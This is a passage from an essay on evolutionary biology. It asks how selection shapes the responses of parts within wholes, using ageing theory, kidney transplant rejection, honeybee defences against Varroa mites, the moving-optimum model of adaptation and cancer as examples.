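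Conflict could also make social genes vary. When unrelated amoebae gather in one slug, each lineage would do better by supplying spores and leaving the others to form the stalk, and this contest can keep several variants of a gene in circulation. But de Oliveira and colleagues found that the extra variation included changes that leave the protein the same, which such a contest wouldn't be expected to preserve. They also examined genes whose activity differs between future stalk cells and future spore cells, where conflict should be easiest to find. These varied more than average too, but only because many are active solely in the social stage. The excess disappeared when the researchers excluded those genes. A group of genes that were inactive at every stage measured, and that are presumably needed in some other rare condition, showed the same signs of weak selection.

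*Inferring Adaptive Codon Preference to Understand Sources of Selection* reports similar evidence. The genetic code has several spellings for most of the building blocks of proteins, and selection slightly favours some spellings over others. The amoeba's social genes use the favoured spellings less consistently than its other genes.

This is fairly direct evidence for the frequency term in *f* × *e*, though it comes from DNA rather than from measurements of how well the amoebae build their stalks. Selection on the social genes is weaker, but it still removes many harmful mutations, and the amoebae still form working stalks. A response can therefore survive long periods without use if it matters enough when it is needed.

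### Ageing as a test

Many animals never reach old age, even if their bodies could last that long, because predators, disease or hunger kill them first. If selection on a response depends on how often animals face the situation it is for, their bodies should cope worse with the problems of old age than with those of youth.

The biologist Peter Medawar proposed this explanation of ageing in 1952. In a hypothetical population of animals that never age, breed at a constant rate from birth, and have a 10% chance of dying in an accident each year, about 35% survive ten years, 4% survive thirty, and fewer than 3 in 100,000 survive a hundred. A gene that kills its carriers at age ten reduces their expected offspring by 35%, but one that kills at thirty reduces them by only 4%, because most carriers are already dead by then. With an effective population of 10,000, a gene that kills at a hundred falls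 below the drift barrier, because 10,000 × 0.000027 is about 0.27. Medawar argued that harmful mutations with late effects would build up in a population, so that animals that at first did not age would begin to age.

George C. Williams added a second explanation in 1957. Some genes that help the young also harm the old. In the example above, selection would favour a gene that gave an animal 5% more offspring but killed it at thirty, because the gain exceeds the 4% loss.

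In 1966 William Hamilton derived how strongly selection acts on survival at each age. The strength depends on how many offspring an individual can still expect after that age, discounted by its chance of living that long. It stays constant until the age at which a species first breeds, then falls, and reaches zero when breeding ends. In species whose older members help raise their relatives' young, the calculation must also include that help.

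Experiments with fruit flies support the general idea. Michael Rose reported in 1984 that populations bred from older flies evolved longer lives, and that their females laid fewer eggs when young, as Williams's account predicts. Kimberly Hughes and colleagues found in 2002 that inbreeding damaged reproduction more in old flies than in young ones, which would be expected if harmful late-acting mutations had built up, as Medawar thought. Steven Austad reported in 1993 that wild Virginia opossums on an island with few predators aged more slowly than those on the mainland.

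Other evidence fits less well. David Reznick and colleagues expected guppies from streams with many predators to age earlier than those from safer streams. In 2004 they reported that in the laboratory the guppies from dangerous streams lived longer and kept breeding longer, although their swimming declined faster with age. In 2014 Owen Jones and colleagues compared 46 species of animals, plants and algae and found that in some, including the desert tortoise, the risk of death falls with age over much of adult life.

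Some of these results may count against particular predictions more than against Hamilton's calculation. Jacob Moorad and colleagues argued in 2019 that extra deaths do not by themselves speed up the evolution of ageing if they affect all ages equally. Their effect depends on whether they are concentrated among the old and on how they change population growth. A tortoise that keeps growing may lay more eggs as it gets older, which would keep selection on late survival strong for longer. But these explanations make the theory harder to test, because predicting how a species should age then requires knowing a good deal about it.

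The mutations that a cell's DNA gains each year provide another test. Selection among bodies should limit them most where they would do the most harm over the lifetimes that animals actually live. de Manuel and colleagues report that in the lining of the colon, longer-lived mammals gain fewer mutations per year, so mice and humans reach the end of their lives with similar totals. But human blood stem cells gain more mutations per year than the comparison with mice would suggest, perhaps because the same mutation does more harm in a mouse.

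The effect term matters here too. A mutation in a cell that produces sperm can pass to every cell of the offspring, and sperm-producing cells gain mutations about ten times more slowly than neurons do. The body soon replaces many of its white blood cells and skin cells, so de Manuel and colleagues expect little direct selection on the mutation rates of those cells. They don't yet have data from enough species and tissues to test this properly.

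If Medawar's explanation of ageing is right about a given decline, the body fails because selection had too little effect on what happens in old age. If Williams's is right, selection did act on the gene's harmful late effects, but its early benefits outweighed them. Only Medawar's explanation resembles coverage failure. There is good evidence that selection weakens with age, but a body's failure in old age doesn't necessarily come from an untested response.

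### Counting situations

A part may face a huge number of situations, because each combination of features is a different situation. Thirty yes-or-no features, such as whether it is hot, whether food is short and whether an intruder is present, make 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion.

Suppose there are about 1.07 billion possible situations, and each member of a population of 10,000 meets 1,000 of them in its life. If no situation ever repeats, the population meets 10 million per generation and needs about 107 generations to meet them all. If situations come up at random, many will recur before others have appeared at all, and meeting them all takes about 2,300 generations.

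Meeting a situation once is also far from enough for selection to shape the response to it. In this example, any given situation arises in fewer than one life in a million. Multiplying that frequency by the population size of 10,000 gives about 0.009, so even a life-or-death response would fall well below the drift barrier. The population would need more than a million members to bring the product up to one. With only 20 features, there would be about a million situations and the product for a life-or-death response would be 9.5, halving with each further feature.

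In 1956 the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby stated a related limit, the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of distinguishable states something can be in, or the logarithm of that number. The law applies to a regulator, such as a thermostat, that responds to disturbances to keep some outcome steady. If a given response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance, then *D* disturbances and *R* available responses produce at least *D*/*R* different outcomes. A cell that can carry on, stop dividing, become senescent or kill itself has four responses, so if it faced 1.07 billion such disturbances, it could not reduce the number of outcomes below about 268 million. To guarantee a single good outcome, it would need as many responses as disturbances.

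Ashby's law concerns how many responses a regulator must have, and the counting argument builds on this to address how long selection would take to supply them. The law also applies to regulators that were designed by an engineer or that learned their responses, so it does not show that the responses have to come from selection.

Both calculations also assume that each situation needs its own response, which is rarely true. A cell doesn't need a separate response for each cause of DNA damage if self-destruction is the best response to all of them. If only five of the thirty features affect which response is best, there are just 32 cases to cover, and each comes up constantly. Selection therefore has far less to test when the same response works across many similar situations.

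A rule that leaves out most features of a situation works only while those features don't matter. For example, a damaged cell that destroys itself does so regardless of how many other cells are damaged, but that number may matter a great deal after a high dose of radiation to the whole body.

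## What do parts do in situations that selection never tested?

When a part meets a situation that selection never tested, its response may help the whole, have no effect on it, or kill it. The mice that die after a high dose of radiation are uncertain evidence of coverage failure, because their deaths may be a side effect of a good compromise. Organ transplants and a mite that attacks honeybees are clearer cases, because the situation is new and we can check whether the parts gain anything by harming the whole.

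### A donated kidney

Before the twentieth century, no human immune system had been exposed to a working kidney from another person. A transplant is the best treatment for people whose own kidneys have failed, according to *A Role for Human Renal Tubular Epithelial Cells in Direct Allo-Recognition*. But unless drugs suppress them, the recipient's immune cells usually destroy the new kidney, even if the patient will die without it.

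Nearly all the body's cells display fragments of the proteins inside them. Molecules called human leukocyte antigens (HLA) hold these fragments on the cell's surface, where T cells can bind to them. A cell infected with a virus also displays fragments of viral protein, and T cells whose receptors fit those fragments kill it. As T cells mature, the body eliminates most of those that react strongly to its own HLA. It cannot eliminate the ones that react to a stranger's HLA in this way, because it has never encountered that HLA. HLA varies so much that two unrelated people seldom have the same types.

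Rejection often begins with the donor's dendritic cells, immune cells that arrive inside the kidney. Inflammation from the surgery prompts these cells to move to the recipient's lymph nodes, according to *Alloantibody Generation and Effector Function Following Sensitization to Human Leukocyte Antigen*. There the recipient's T cells bind directly to the donor's HLA. *Graft rejection across solid organ transplants* explains that CD8 T cells respond to class I HLA, which nearly every cell with a nucleus carries, and CD4 T cells respond to class II, which is found mainly on certain immune cells. Both types multiply. CD8 cells then enter the kidney and kill its cells, while CD4 cells stimulate other parts of the immune system. This direct recognition happens only in transplants between individuals, according to *Pre-existing Alloreactive T and B Cells and Their Possible Relevance*.

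A slower attack takes the route the body normally uses against microbes. The recipient's own immune cells take up HLA that the kidney has shed, cut it into fragments and display these to CD4 T cells, which help other cells make antibodies against the kidney. *T cell Allorecognition Pathways in Solid Organ Transplantation* finds little evidence for a neat division in which the direct route causes early rejection and the slower one causes late rejection, though many accounts describe it that way. *What Is Direct Allorecognition?* reviews mouse experiments indicating that the recipient's T cells drive the most damaging responses.

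T cells that recognise the kidney multiply just as T cells that recognise a virus do, and the body depends on this response to fight infection. Bodies whose T cells respond this way survived more infections, which explains the response without any conflict between the cells and the body. The T cells that attack the kidney come to outnumber those that ignore it, so in a narrow sense they gain by attacking, but they haven't mutated and escaped the body's control, as cancer cells have.

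The same T cells don't attack a kidney from an identical twin. In 1954 Joseph Murray and his colleagues in Boston transplanted a kidney from one twin to the other without suppressing the recipient's immune system, and the recipient lived for another eight years. Shortly before, David Hume and his colleagues at the same hospital had given nine patients kidneys from unrelated donors, and none of those kidneys worked for more than about six months.

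Surgeons began using azathioprine, which suppresses the immune system, in the early 1960s. *A randomized clinical trial of cyclosporine in cadaveric renal transplantation* (1983) compared it with a newer drug, cyclosporine, in 209 people who received kidneys from dead donors. Both groups also took the steroid prednisone. An estimated 64.0% of kidneys were still working after a year with azathioprine, compared with 80.4% with cyclosporine. *A single institution randomized prospective trial of cyclosporine* found no significant difference in how long the kidneys survived, although rejection episodes in the first year were less common with cyclosporine (34% against 60%). The larger improvement had come earlier, when kidneys from unrelated donors went from almost always failing to surviving a year more often than not. The drugs, better donor matching and better surgery all contributed to that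 improvement.

Drugs have not ended rejection. *PD-L1's Role in Preventing Alloreactive T Cell Responses* reports that 50,301 transplanted kidneys failed in the United States between 2000 and 2014, and attributes 48% of these failures to chronic rejection and 12% to acute rejection.

Mammals encountered some foreign tissue as they evolved. A fetus carries HLA genes from its father, and mothers do not normally reject it, partly because the outer cells of the placenta display few of the usual HLA molecules. Selection had many millions of years to test that arrangement. It may also have favoured attacking foreign cells in some cases, since a few cancers are contagious. Tasmanian devils, for example, spread a lethal facial tumour by biting one another. But our ancestors did not receive kidney transplants, so selection could not favour T cells that tolerated them.

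### Two honeybees and one mite

The western honeybee (*Apis mellifera*) and the eastern honeybee (*Apis cerana*) both have a long history of selection among colonies, but only the eastern species' history included *Varroa destructor*, a mite that feeds on bees and breeds beside their young. *Natural selection, selective breeding, and the evolution of resistance of honeybees* (van Alphen and Fernhout, 2020) traces the mite's spread to settlers who took western bees to the far east of Russia in the mid-1800s. The mite reached Moscow in the 1950s, and western Europe and North America by the early 1980s.

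A female mite enters a brood cell just before the workers seal it with wax. She feeds on the developing bee and lays eggs, and her daughters leave with the young bee when it emerges. Mites also spread viruses, especially deformed wing virus. Western colonies usually die within two or three years if beekeepers don't treat them, while eastern colonies survive.

Page, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Social apoptosis in honey bee superorganisms*, tested how the young bees themselves respond to mites. They placed mites in the newly sealed cells of 314 worker larvae from six western colonies and from 14 eastern colonies in three parts of Thailand. As a control, they opened and resealed other cells without adding a mite. They kept the combs in an incubator so that adult workers could not interfere, and opened the cells a day before the bees were due to emerge.

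Western larvae developed much the same with or without a mite. In all three eastern populations, more of the infested brood had stopped developing at an early stage, and most of the bees still larvae or just beginning to pupate were dead.

In a second experiment, Page and colleagues pricked larvae with a sterile glass point about as wide as a mite's mouthparts. Eastern larvae died sooner and in greater numbers than western ones. When the researchers returned pricked larvae to their colonies, eastern workers also removed more of them, and faster.

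The mite's offspring must feed on a living bee until they mature, so the death of an infested larva can stop the mite reproducing. Page and colleagues call this "social apoptosis", because the colony avoids a growing infestation by losing one member, much as a body avoids a tumour by losing a damaged cell. A western larva that survives infestation keeps the mite's offspring alive and endangers its colony. Conflict between the larva and its colony can hardly explain this survival, since workers rarely have offspring of their own.

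One weakness of the experiment was that Page and colleagues sealed the western cells with their original wax and the eastern ones with paper tissue, though the control cells in each species had the same seal as the infested ones. In *Reproduction of parasitic mites Varroa destructor in original and new honeybee hosts*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2018) resealed both kinds of cell with wax in a Chinese population and again found that far more of the infested eastern brood developed abnormally. When eastern brood developed normally, mites bred on it as successfully as on western brood. But in hives with adult workers, only five of 60 infested eastern bees were still developing normally the day before they should have emerged, and only three of the mites had produced daughters that had probably mated.

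Both studies took their mites from western colonies, where viruses are more common, so Lin and colleagues could not rule out that viruses killed the eastern larvae. Pricking larvae with a sterile point also killed them, which suggests that injury alone can kill them, but it doesn't show what happens when a mite is present.

The early deaths may not be an adaptation either, since eastern larvae might be fragile for some other reason. But selection had long tested that fragility with the mite present, and had never tested the hardiness of western larvae under that condition.

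The larvae also probably don't account for the whole difference in survival. *Go East for Better Honey Bee Health* (Lin, Page and colleagues, 2016) reports that eastern workers are faster than western workers at removing dead or unhealthy brood in general. Van Alphen and Fernhout add that eastern bees often groom mites off themselves and one another. In eastern colonies the mite breeds successfully almost only on males, which the colony raises for three or four months a year. Workers leave heavily infested males sealed in their cells to die with the mites. Beekeeping puts western bees at greater risk, because large colonies crowded together help the mite spread.

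### Western colonies left untreated

If western colonies died because selection had not tested their responses to the mite, those responses should improve where people let selection proceed. The table combines outcomes from van Alphen and Fernhout; *Parallel evolution of Varroa resistance in honey bees* by Grindrod and Martin (2021); and *Recapping and mite removal behaviour in Cuba* by Rodríguez Luis, Grindrod and colleagues (2022).

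| Place | What happened after the mite arrived | Later state of the untreated colonies |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | About 30% of colonies collapsed at the peak | Resistant within three to seven years |
| Cuba | About 8,000 colonies died in 1997, with further losses later | About 220,000 colonies, untreated for over two decades |
| Gotland, Sweden | 13 of 188 colonies survived four years | Partly resistant, but inbred |
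| Arnot Forest, New York | As many wild colonies in 2002 as in 1978 | Resistant by about 2015 |
| Fernando de Noronha, Brazil | No colony losses | Resistant |

Grindrod and Martin pooled results from 60 papers. Resistant western colonies removed 38% of their infested brood on average, compared with 22% in susceptible colonies. In resistant colonies, 45% of mites failed to produce a mated daughter, compared with 17% in susceptible ones. Workers in resistant colonies also opened and resealed more of the infested cells. Rodríguez Luis and colleagues report that colonies that have never been exposed to the mite open and reseal only about 2% of their cells.

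These responses grew out of an older one, the removal of larvae killed by bacterial or fungal diseases. A western pupa usually survives the mite, however, so it doesn't show the signs of a dead larva. In one experiment that van Alphen and Fernhout describe, colonies' readiness to remove frozen brood explained 55% of the variation in their removal of infested brood, but other studies have found a much weaker link or none. Mondet, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *Specific Cues Associated With Honey Bee Social Defence*, found that infested western brood gives off cues of its own, which some workers could use to choose the right cells. Selection could therefore build on a response that already covered part of the new situation.

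Grindrod and Martin think that removing infested brood also explains why so many mites fail to breed. *Mite non‐reproduction is not a consequence of the brood removal behavior* disputes this, so there is more agreement that resistance has evolved than on how it works.

The new response can also harm the colony. In a computer model that Grindrod and Martin used, the mite population shrinks if workers remove more than 40% of infested pupae, but the colony collapses if they remove more than 40% of all the brood in spring. A sudden invasion by mites could therefore make workers remove so many young bees that the colony dies. Grindrod and Martin suggest this may be why resistant colonies often die after people move them to a new area. *Reproduction of Varroa destructor depends on well-timed host cell recapping* also notes that resistant bees lost their advantage over the mite when people introduced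 them to a foreign environment.

Resistance is still uncommon in most of Europe and North America. Beekeepers there treat their colonies for mites, which weakens selection, and queens mate with males from many colonies, which dilutes any resistance that develops. Chong-Echavez and Baer (2026), in *Varroa mite resistance in a hybrid honey bee (Apis mellifera) population*, monitored 236 colonies in southern California for four years and found 68% fewer mites on local hybrid bees than on commercial ones. The researchers treated any colony with too many mites, so the study did not test whether the hybrids would survive untreated.

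### Evolutionary traps

Much more research concerns whole organisms that respond badly to new conditions. In 2002 the biologists Martin Schlaepfer, Michael Runge and Paul Sherman introduced the term "evolutionary trap" for cases in which a cue that once led an animal to a good choice now leads it to a bad one. A 2013 review by Bruce Robertson, Jennifer Rehage and Andrew Sih described such traps in how animals choose food, mates and places to live.

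Many insects that breed in water find it by the polarised light it reflects (light whose waves vibrate mostly in one direction). Asphalt and glass can polarise light more strongly than a stream does, so insects lay their eggs there and the eggs die, as *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* explains. Pesticides can also set off water fleas' defences against predators when no predator is present, according to *Ecological and evolutionary factors of intraspecific variation in inducible defenses*.

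Bats find obstacles by calling and listening for echoes. In nature, smooth vertical surfaces are rare, and no echo from ahead usually means a clear path. But a smooth vertical surface reflects the calls away from an approaching bat, so it sounds like open space until the bat is very close. In a 2017 study, Stefan Greif and colleagues flew 21 greater mouse-eared bats through a dark tunnel with a smooth metal plate on one wall, and 19 hit the plate at least once.

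Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015), in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, modelled how such mistakes affect populations spread over many habitat patches. In their model, traps did the most damage when they covered much of the habitat, were very attractive and greatly reduced survival or reproduction. Adaptation can also create a trap. *Trapped by habitat choice* reports one that emerged during an evolution experiment, and argues that traps last longest when animals inherit their preferences directly.

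These are failures of whole organisms. A bat that hits a plate harms itself, and no larger whole depended on its flying well. The bats are still relevant to cells and worker bees, because selection in past situations shaped how all of them respond. But how often animals fall into traps is a poor estimate of how often parts fail their wholes, because an animal can sometimes learn from a bad choice, whereas a larva that responds badly to a mite cannot try again.

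### Are the known failures typical?

Doctors study rejected kidneys and beekeepers report dead colonies, but few people write about the many new substances and surroundings that cells handle without trouble. Ecologists who look for traps will likewise record more traps than harmless changes. The published cases show that untested responses can be disastrous, but probably overstate how often they are.

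Cells respond well to some situations that selection never tested. In the 1950s the Swedish physician Per-Ingvar Brånemark put titanium devices into the leg bones of rabbits and found them hard to remove because the bone had bonded to the metal. Vertebrates had no evolutionary history with titanium implants, yet dentists now rely on this bonding to anchor artificial teeth. A cornea that Eduard Zirm transplanted in 1905 also stayed clear, more than half a century before surgeons had the immunosuppressant azathioprine. The cornea has no blood vessels, so the recipient's immune cells have less access to it than to a kidney. Immune cells can also defeat viruses that no ancestor ever met, although they do this through an evolved ability to learn.

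Cells that cope with a small amount of a new substance may fail when there is a lot of it. Liver cells convert most of a normal dose of the painkiller paracetamol (acetaminophen) into harmless products. They turn a little of it into a poison, which they neutralise with glutathione. After a large overdose the glutathione runs out, and the poison may kill so many liver cells that the person dies.

The successes are a biased sample as well. Surgeons had tried many other metals that corroded or inflamed the surrounding tissue, and titanium became common because it did neither. Drug companies drop most cell-poisoning compounds before they go on sale. Some of the worst failures may also be missing from the record, because a population that dies out before anyone studies it leaves little evidence of what went wrong.

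To avoid both kinds of bias, you would have to choose new situations without knowing how they turned out, then count the results. The spread of *Varroa* comes fairly close to this for one situation, because the mite reached nearly every western honeybee population in the world. The outcomes ranged from no losses on Fernando de Noronha to the death of 93% of colonies on Gotland. Some of the populations that fared better had advantages unrelated to any response to the mite that selection had tested. The mites on Fernando de Noronha arrived without deformed wing virus, and the wild bees in Arnot Forest lived in small, widely separated colonies that swarmed often, which slowed the mite's growth. But biologists paid attention to *Varroa* because it killed so many bees, so it cannot represent new parasites in general.

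Weightlessness affects every part of the body at once, and none of our ancestors lived in it. Astronauts' hearts, lungs and intestines keep working for months, but their bones lose mineral, roughly 1% per month at the hip, unless the astronauts exercise hard. Bone cells remove bone that carries little load, which saves material on Earth but weakens a skeleton that will have to bear weight again after landing.

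Some of these successes may have come in situations similar to ones that selection had already tested. Titanium may resemble something that bone cells had already met, and lying down may have prepared our ancestors' hearts for weightlessness. But if every success counts as a tested situation, no evidence could refute the premise, so researchers have to identify the similarity before they know the outcome. They can do this for western bees, which had a tested response to dead brood. Because the mite usually leaves the brood alive, the bees should respond weakly, and susceptible colonies do remove only 22% of their infested brood.

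The damage also depends on how many new situations a whole meets. If a whole met 50 during its life, each with an independent 2% chance of provoking a fatal response from its parts, it would have a 36% chance of surviving them all. If the risk were 0.1% each time, its chance would be 95%. Nobody has a representative enough sample to say which risk is closer to the real one for cells or bees.

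## How fast can the environment change before selection falls behind?

A honeybee colony does best if its workers remove diseased brood readily, but not so readily that they also destroy healthy young. The best level of removal depends on how common disease is. If a disease becomes a little more common every year, the best level keeps rising, and selection among colonies has to keep raising the actual level to match. Step 5 of the argument claims that selection falls behind when such changes come fast enough. Michael Lynch and Russell Lande published a model in 1993 for estimating how fast that is, and Reinhard Bürger and Lynch developed it further in 1995.

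### The moving-optimum model

In this example, the trait is how readily a colony's workers remove brood. It is measured in standard deviations, so one unit is roughly how far a typical colony is from the average. The best value of the trait, or optimum, rises by *k* units per generation. The lag, *L*, is how far the average colony is behind the optimum.

Colonies further from the optimum leave fewer descendants, and the number falls off along a bell-shaped curve. Let *r* be the rate at which a population with no lag would grow, and let *V* measure the width of the curve. A population with lag *L* then grows at the rate

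*r* − *L*²/(2*V*)

The lag also determines how fast the population evolves. In Gardner's formula, the trait's average changes by the heritable variance, *G*, multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait. At a distance *L* from the optimum, that slope is *L*/*V*, so the average rises by *GL*/*V* per generation.

When the optimum starts to move, the lag is small, so selection is weak and the population falls behind. As the lag grows, selection gets stronger, until the average rises as fast as the optimum. At that point *GL*/*V* equals *k*, so the lag settles at

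*L* = *kV*/*G*

This lag costs the population *L*²/(2*V*) of its growth. The population can only just replace itself if the cost equals *r*, and solving for *k* gives the critical rate of change:

critical *k* = *G*√(2*r*/*V*)

If the optimum keeps moving faster than this, the population eventually dies out. *Quantitative-Genetic Models and Changing Environments* (Bürger and Krall, 2004) derives nearly the same results, with small corrections for finite populations.

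Suppose 30% of the variation among colonies is heritable (*G* = 0.3), *V* is 20, and a population with no lag grows by about 10% per generation (*r* = 0.1). The critical rate is then 0.3 × √(0.2/20), or 0.03 standard deviations per generation, and at that rate the population lags by 2 standard deviations.

| Movement of the optimum per generation | Steady lag | Growth lost | Growth left |
|---|---|---|---|
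| 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.011 | 0.089 |
| 0.02 | 1.33 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| 0.03 | 2.00 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 2.67 | 0.178 | −0.078 |
| 0.06 | 4.00 | 0.400 | −0.300 |

The lag takes time to build up, so a population can look healthy long after the change has become too fast for it. If the optimum moves at 0.06, twice the critical rate, about 46 generations pass before the lag reaches 2 and the population starts to shrink. At 0.033, this takes about 160 generations. During that time the trait is evolving in the right direction, so an observer could easily conclude that the population is keeping up.

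The formula implies that populations cope less well when selection is weak, since a wider curve (a larger *V*) lowers the critical rate. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, explain that under weak selection a population has to fall far behind the optimum before it evolves as fast as its environment changes. Very strong selection is also dangerous because it uses up heritable variation and kills even individuals close to the optimum.

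Wholes that produce many offspring can also persist for a long time while their parts serve them badly. In the example, the population reaches its limit when the average colony does only about 10% worse than it would at the optimum. If *r* were 1, the critical rate would be 0.095, and a population at that limit could hold steady with colonies leaving 37% as many descendants as they would at the optimum.

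### What the model assumes

The model covers a single trait that depends on many genes, each with a small effect. The optimum moves at a constant speed, the heritable variance stays the same, and the population is large enough that chance has little effect. The model leaves out plasticity, which can raise the critical rate.

Some of these assumptions make the model too pessimistic. Kopp and Matuszewski report that when the optimum starts moving, previously rare gene variants spread, and heritable variance can increase up to fourfold in effective populations above 5,000. A fourfold increase would quadruple the critical rate. But the increase takes time, and it hardly happens in effective populations below 200 or 300.

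Other assumptions make it too optimistic. Many genes affect several traits, and in Bürger and Krall's simulations populations died out sooner when the genes that had to change also affected a second trait whose optimum stayed the same. Small random fluctuations around a steady trend can shorten a population's expected survival time by a factor of ten or more, even if neither the trend nor the fluctuations would be very dangerous alone.

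Asexual populations face a further limit. Hall, Forien and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of the fittest*, show that the usual equations assume an infinite population, which always contains some individual at the optimum. In a finite population, the optimum can move beyond every living individual. Asexual populations can't combine improvements from separate lineages by mating, so later generations all descend from the individuals nearest the optimum. In their simulations, asexual populations collapsed at slower rates of change than the equations predict, while sexual populations matched the predictions. Most animals reproduce sexually, so this limit probably matters more for the cells inside a body than for the body itself.

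Step 5 depends most on the assumption that colonies already vary in the trait that has to change. For example, workers that already remove some brood can evolve to remove more. If a situation is so new that no heritable difference between colonies affects how they respond to it, *G* is zero and so is the critical rate. The model therefore estimates how fast selection can adjust responses that parts already have. Selection may take much longer to produce new ones.

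### Estimates from simulations and wild birds

Bürger and Lynch thought that most populations could sustain about 0.1 standard deviations of change per generation, and possibly only 0.01. Kopp and Matuszewski treat 0.1 as a rule of thumb for the upper limit. Faster change is possible for a while, but usually with heavy losses. During one drought, the average beak size of a population of Darwin's finches rose by 0.66 standard deviations, and 85% of the birds died.

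Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025) estimate a lower maximum rate in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*. They simulated about 120,000 populations of 1,000 individuals, choosing heritability, mutation and most other settings to match measurements from nature. Only 5.1% of the populations survived 240,000 generations of steady change. The survivors typically evolved by 0.03 standard deviations per generation, or 0.019 after a correction for their unusually large supply of new mutations. The theoretical formula gave 0.022 for the same populations. Pagel and colleagues conclude that most species can sustain at most 0.02 to 0.04 standard deviations per generation.

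They also looked at 25 bird populations that have been nesting, laying or migrating earlier as the climate warms. The median change was 0.022 standard deviations per year. If the birds' generations last two to four years, that is 0.044 to 0.088 per generation, which is above the proposed limit. The birds may be in danger, or they may be responding to warmer springs without much genetic change, as researchers who have studied great tits for decades suggest. Populations studied for longer changed more slowly, at rates closer to the limit. But a trait's observed rate of change doesn't show how fast it could have changed, so the field data only weakly support the proposed limit.

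Selection experiments show that genes alone do not limit how fast a population can adapt. Pagel and colleagues cite fruit fly populations whose average bristle number changed by about 0.2 standard deviations per generation for 75 to 90 generations. Such experiments typically remove 80–95% of the animals in each generation and then restore the population to its original size. Few wild populations could recover from such losses repeatedly.

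### Sudden change and evolutionary rescue

A new parasite or pesticide can shift the optimum all at once and leave it there. Richard Gomulkiewicz and Robert Holt analysed this case in 1995. The population shrinks at first because it is badly adapted, but it also evolves towards the new optimum. Biologists call it evolutionary rescue when the population adapts before it dies out.

In the example above, the population can grow at any lag below 2 standard deviations, so a sudden shift smaller than that never makes it shrink. After a shift of 3, a population of 10,000 falls to about 2,200 over 27 generations and then recovers. After a shift of 4, it falls to about 40, few enough that chance events could drive it extinct. After a shift of 5, the calculated minimum is less than one individual. If the optimum moved the same distance at 0.02 per generation, the population would never shrink.

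Population size matters much more for a single shift than in the formula for steady change. A population of 100 would not survive the shift of 4 standard deviations that leaves 40 of the 10,000 alive. A population that survives a single shift can catch up completely with the optimum, which is impossible if the optimum keeps moving faster than the critical rate.

*The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue* (Orr and Unckless, 2014) describes the same fall and recovery when adaptation depends on a single gene, whether the helpful variant is already present or arises by mutation during the decline. The untreated honeybee colonies on Gotland probably came close to this pattern. Most of them died before the survivors' descendants became partly resistant to *Varroa*.

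Gradual change has another advantage that is missing from the moving-optimum model. The University of Washington's *Mutant champions save imperiled species from almost certain extinction* (2013) describes an experiment in which Haley Lindsey, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues grew hundreds of populations of the bacterium *E. coli* and raised the dose of an antibiotic at a gradual, moderate or rapid pace. Populations that survived the gradual and moderate treatments had several mutations in genes known to protect against the drug.

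The researchers then used genetic engineering to test each mutation by itself. Some helped only at low doses. But bacteria with one of these mutations could survive long enough at low doses to gain a second, and the two together protected them at high doses. When the dose rose abruptly, these bacteria died before they could gain the second mutation, so only mutations that worked alone could save a population.

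Gradual change also keeps more bacteria alive, which gives useful mutations more chances to arise. Survival rates alone could not have separated this effect from that of intermediate steps, but the engineered bacteria show that the steps mattered. In the moving-optimum model, the order of mutations doesn't matter because each gene adds its small effect regardless of the others. The experiment is therefore most relevant to responses that depend on a few mutations with large effects.

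### Why the limit is tighter for wholes

The critical rate is measured per generation, so how much environmental change a species can keep up with each year depends on its generation time. At 0.03 standard deviations per generation, a shift of one standard deviation takes about 33 generations. That is about 17 hours for bacteria that divide every half hour and about 900 years for humans, whose generations are about 27 years long. Pagel and colleagues therefore think species with generations longer than three or four years are the most likely to fall behind a warming climate.

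There are also fewer wholes than parts, and small populations lose heritable variation through drift. Kopp and Matuszewski put the rough upper limit on heritable variance in a small population at twice the effective population size times the variance that mutation adds per generation. That added variance is typically 0.001. With an effective population of 50 colonies, *G* could not be much above 0.1, and the critical rate in the example would fall from 0.03 to 0.01.

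Selection among the parts can run through many rounds during the life of one whole. Stem cells in the lining of the human colon divide roughly every five days, or about 2,000 times in one human generation. If a mutant cell's descendants increased by 1% more than their neighbours at each division, and nothing stopped them, their numbers relative to those neighbours would grow several hundred millionfold in the time it takes selection among human bodies to complete one round.

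### Cancer

In 1976 the cancer researcher Peter Nowell described a tumour as a population of cells that evolves by natural selection. As a lineage of cells accumulates helpful mutations, it becomes better at growing at the body's expense.

Most people reach adulthood without cancer despite the difference in speed, partly because whatever a tumour has evolved is almost always lost when the body dies. (The contagious facial tumour of Tasmanian devils is an exception.) Cancer has to start again in each new body, whereas genes that protect against it can pass to the next generation. Selection among bodies has been improving these defences for hundreds of millions of years.

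The p53 response to DNA damage is one such defence. Most human body cells can also divide only a limited number of times, because telomeres, the protective caps on their chromosomes, get shorter with each division. The enzyme telomerase can rebuild the caps, but most adult cells produce little or none of it, and a tumour usually has to switch it back on. In 2007 Andrei Seluanov, Vera Gorbunova and colleagues compared 15 rodent species and found less telomerase activity in the tissues of larger species. Like the elephants' extra copies of *TP53*, this is a correlation, but it fits the idea that larger bodies needed stronger defences.

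The layout of tissues also helps. In the colon, a few stem cells produce all the other cells, which the body sheds within about a week. A mutation in one of these short-lived cells usually disappears before it can do harm. Immune cells also destroy some abnormal cells, and people who take immunosuppressants after a transplant develop cancer at about twice the usual rate.

These defences don't have to evolve as fast as tumours do, because each one works against many mutations, including ones no ancestor ever had. They work as long as cells that are becoming cancerous keep triggering them.

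New conditions can favour faulty cells over normal ones. Chemotherapy, which doctors have used only since the 1940s, damages the DNA of healthy blood stem cells as well as tumour cells. Normal stem cells often stop dividing or die, while those with a faulty *TP53* gene are more likely to survive and keep dividing. In 2015 Terrence Wong and colleagues studied patients who developed leukaemia after treatment for an earlier cancer. Some of them had rare blood cells with the same *TP53* mutation as the leukaemia years before it appeared. In mice with a mixture of normal and mutant stem cells, the mutant ones became more common after chemotherapy.

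This is a conflict failure, since the mutant cells multiply at the body's expense. It arises because selection among bodies never tested one of the body's defences against conflict under chemotherapy. The usual response of damaged cells normally keeps mutants from spreading, but during chemotherapy it clears away the mutants' competitors. Selection among cells can then favour the mutants within a few years, while selection among bodies has had about three generations to act since chemotherapy began. Selection among bodies may never respond much, because most people who receive chemotherapy have already had their children.

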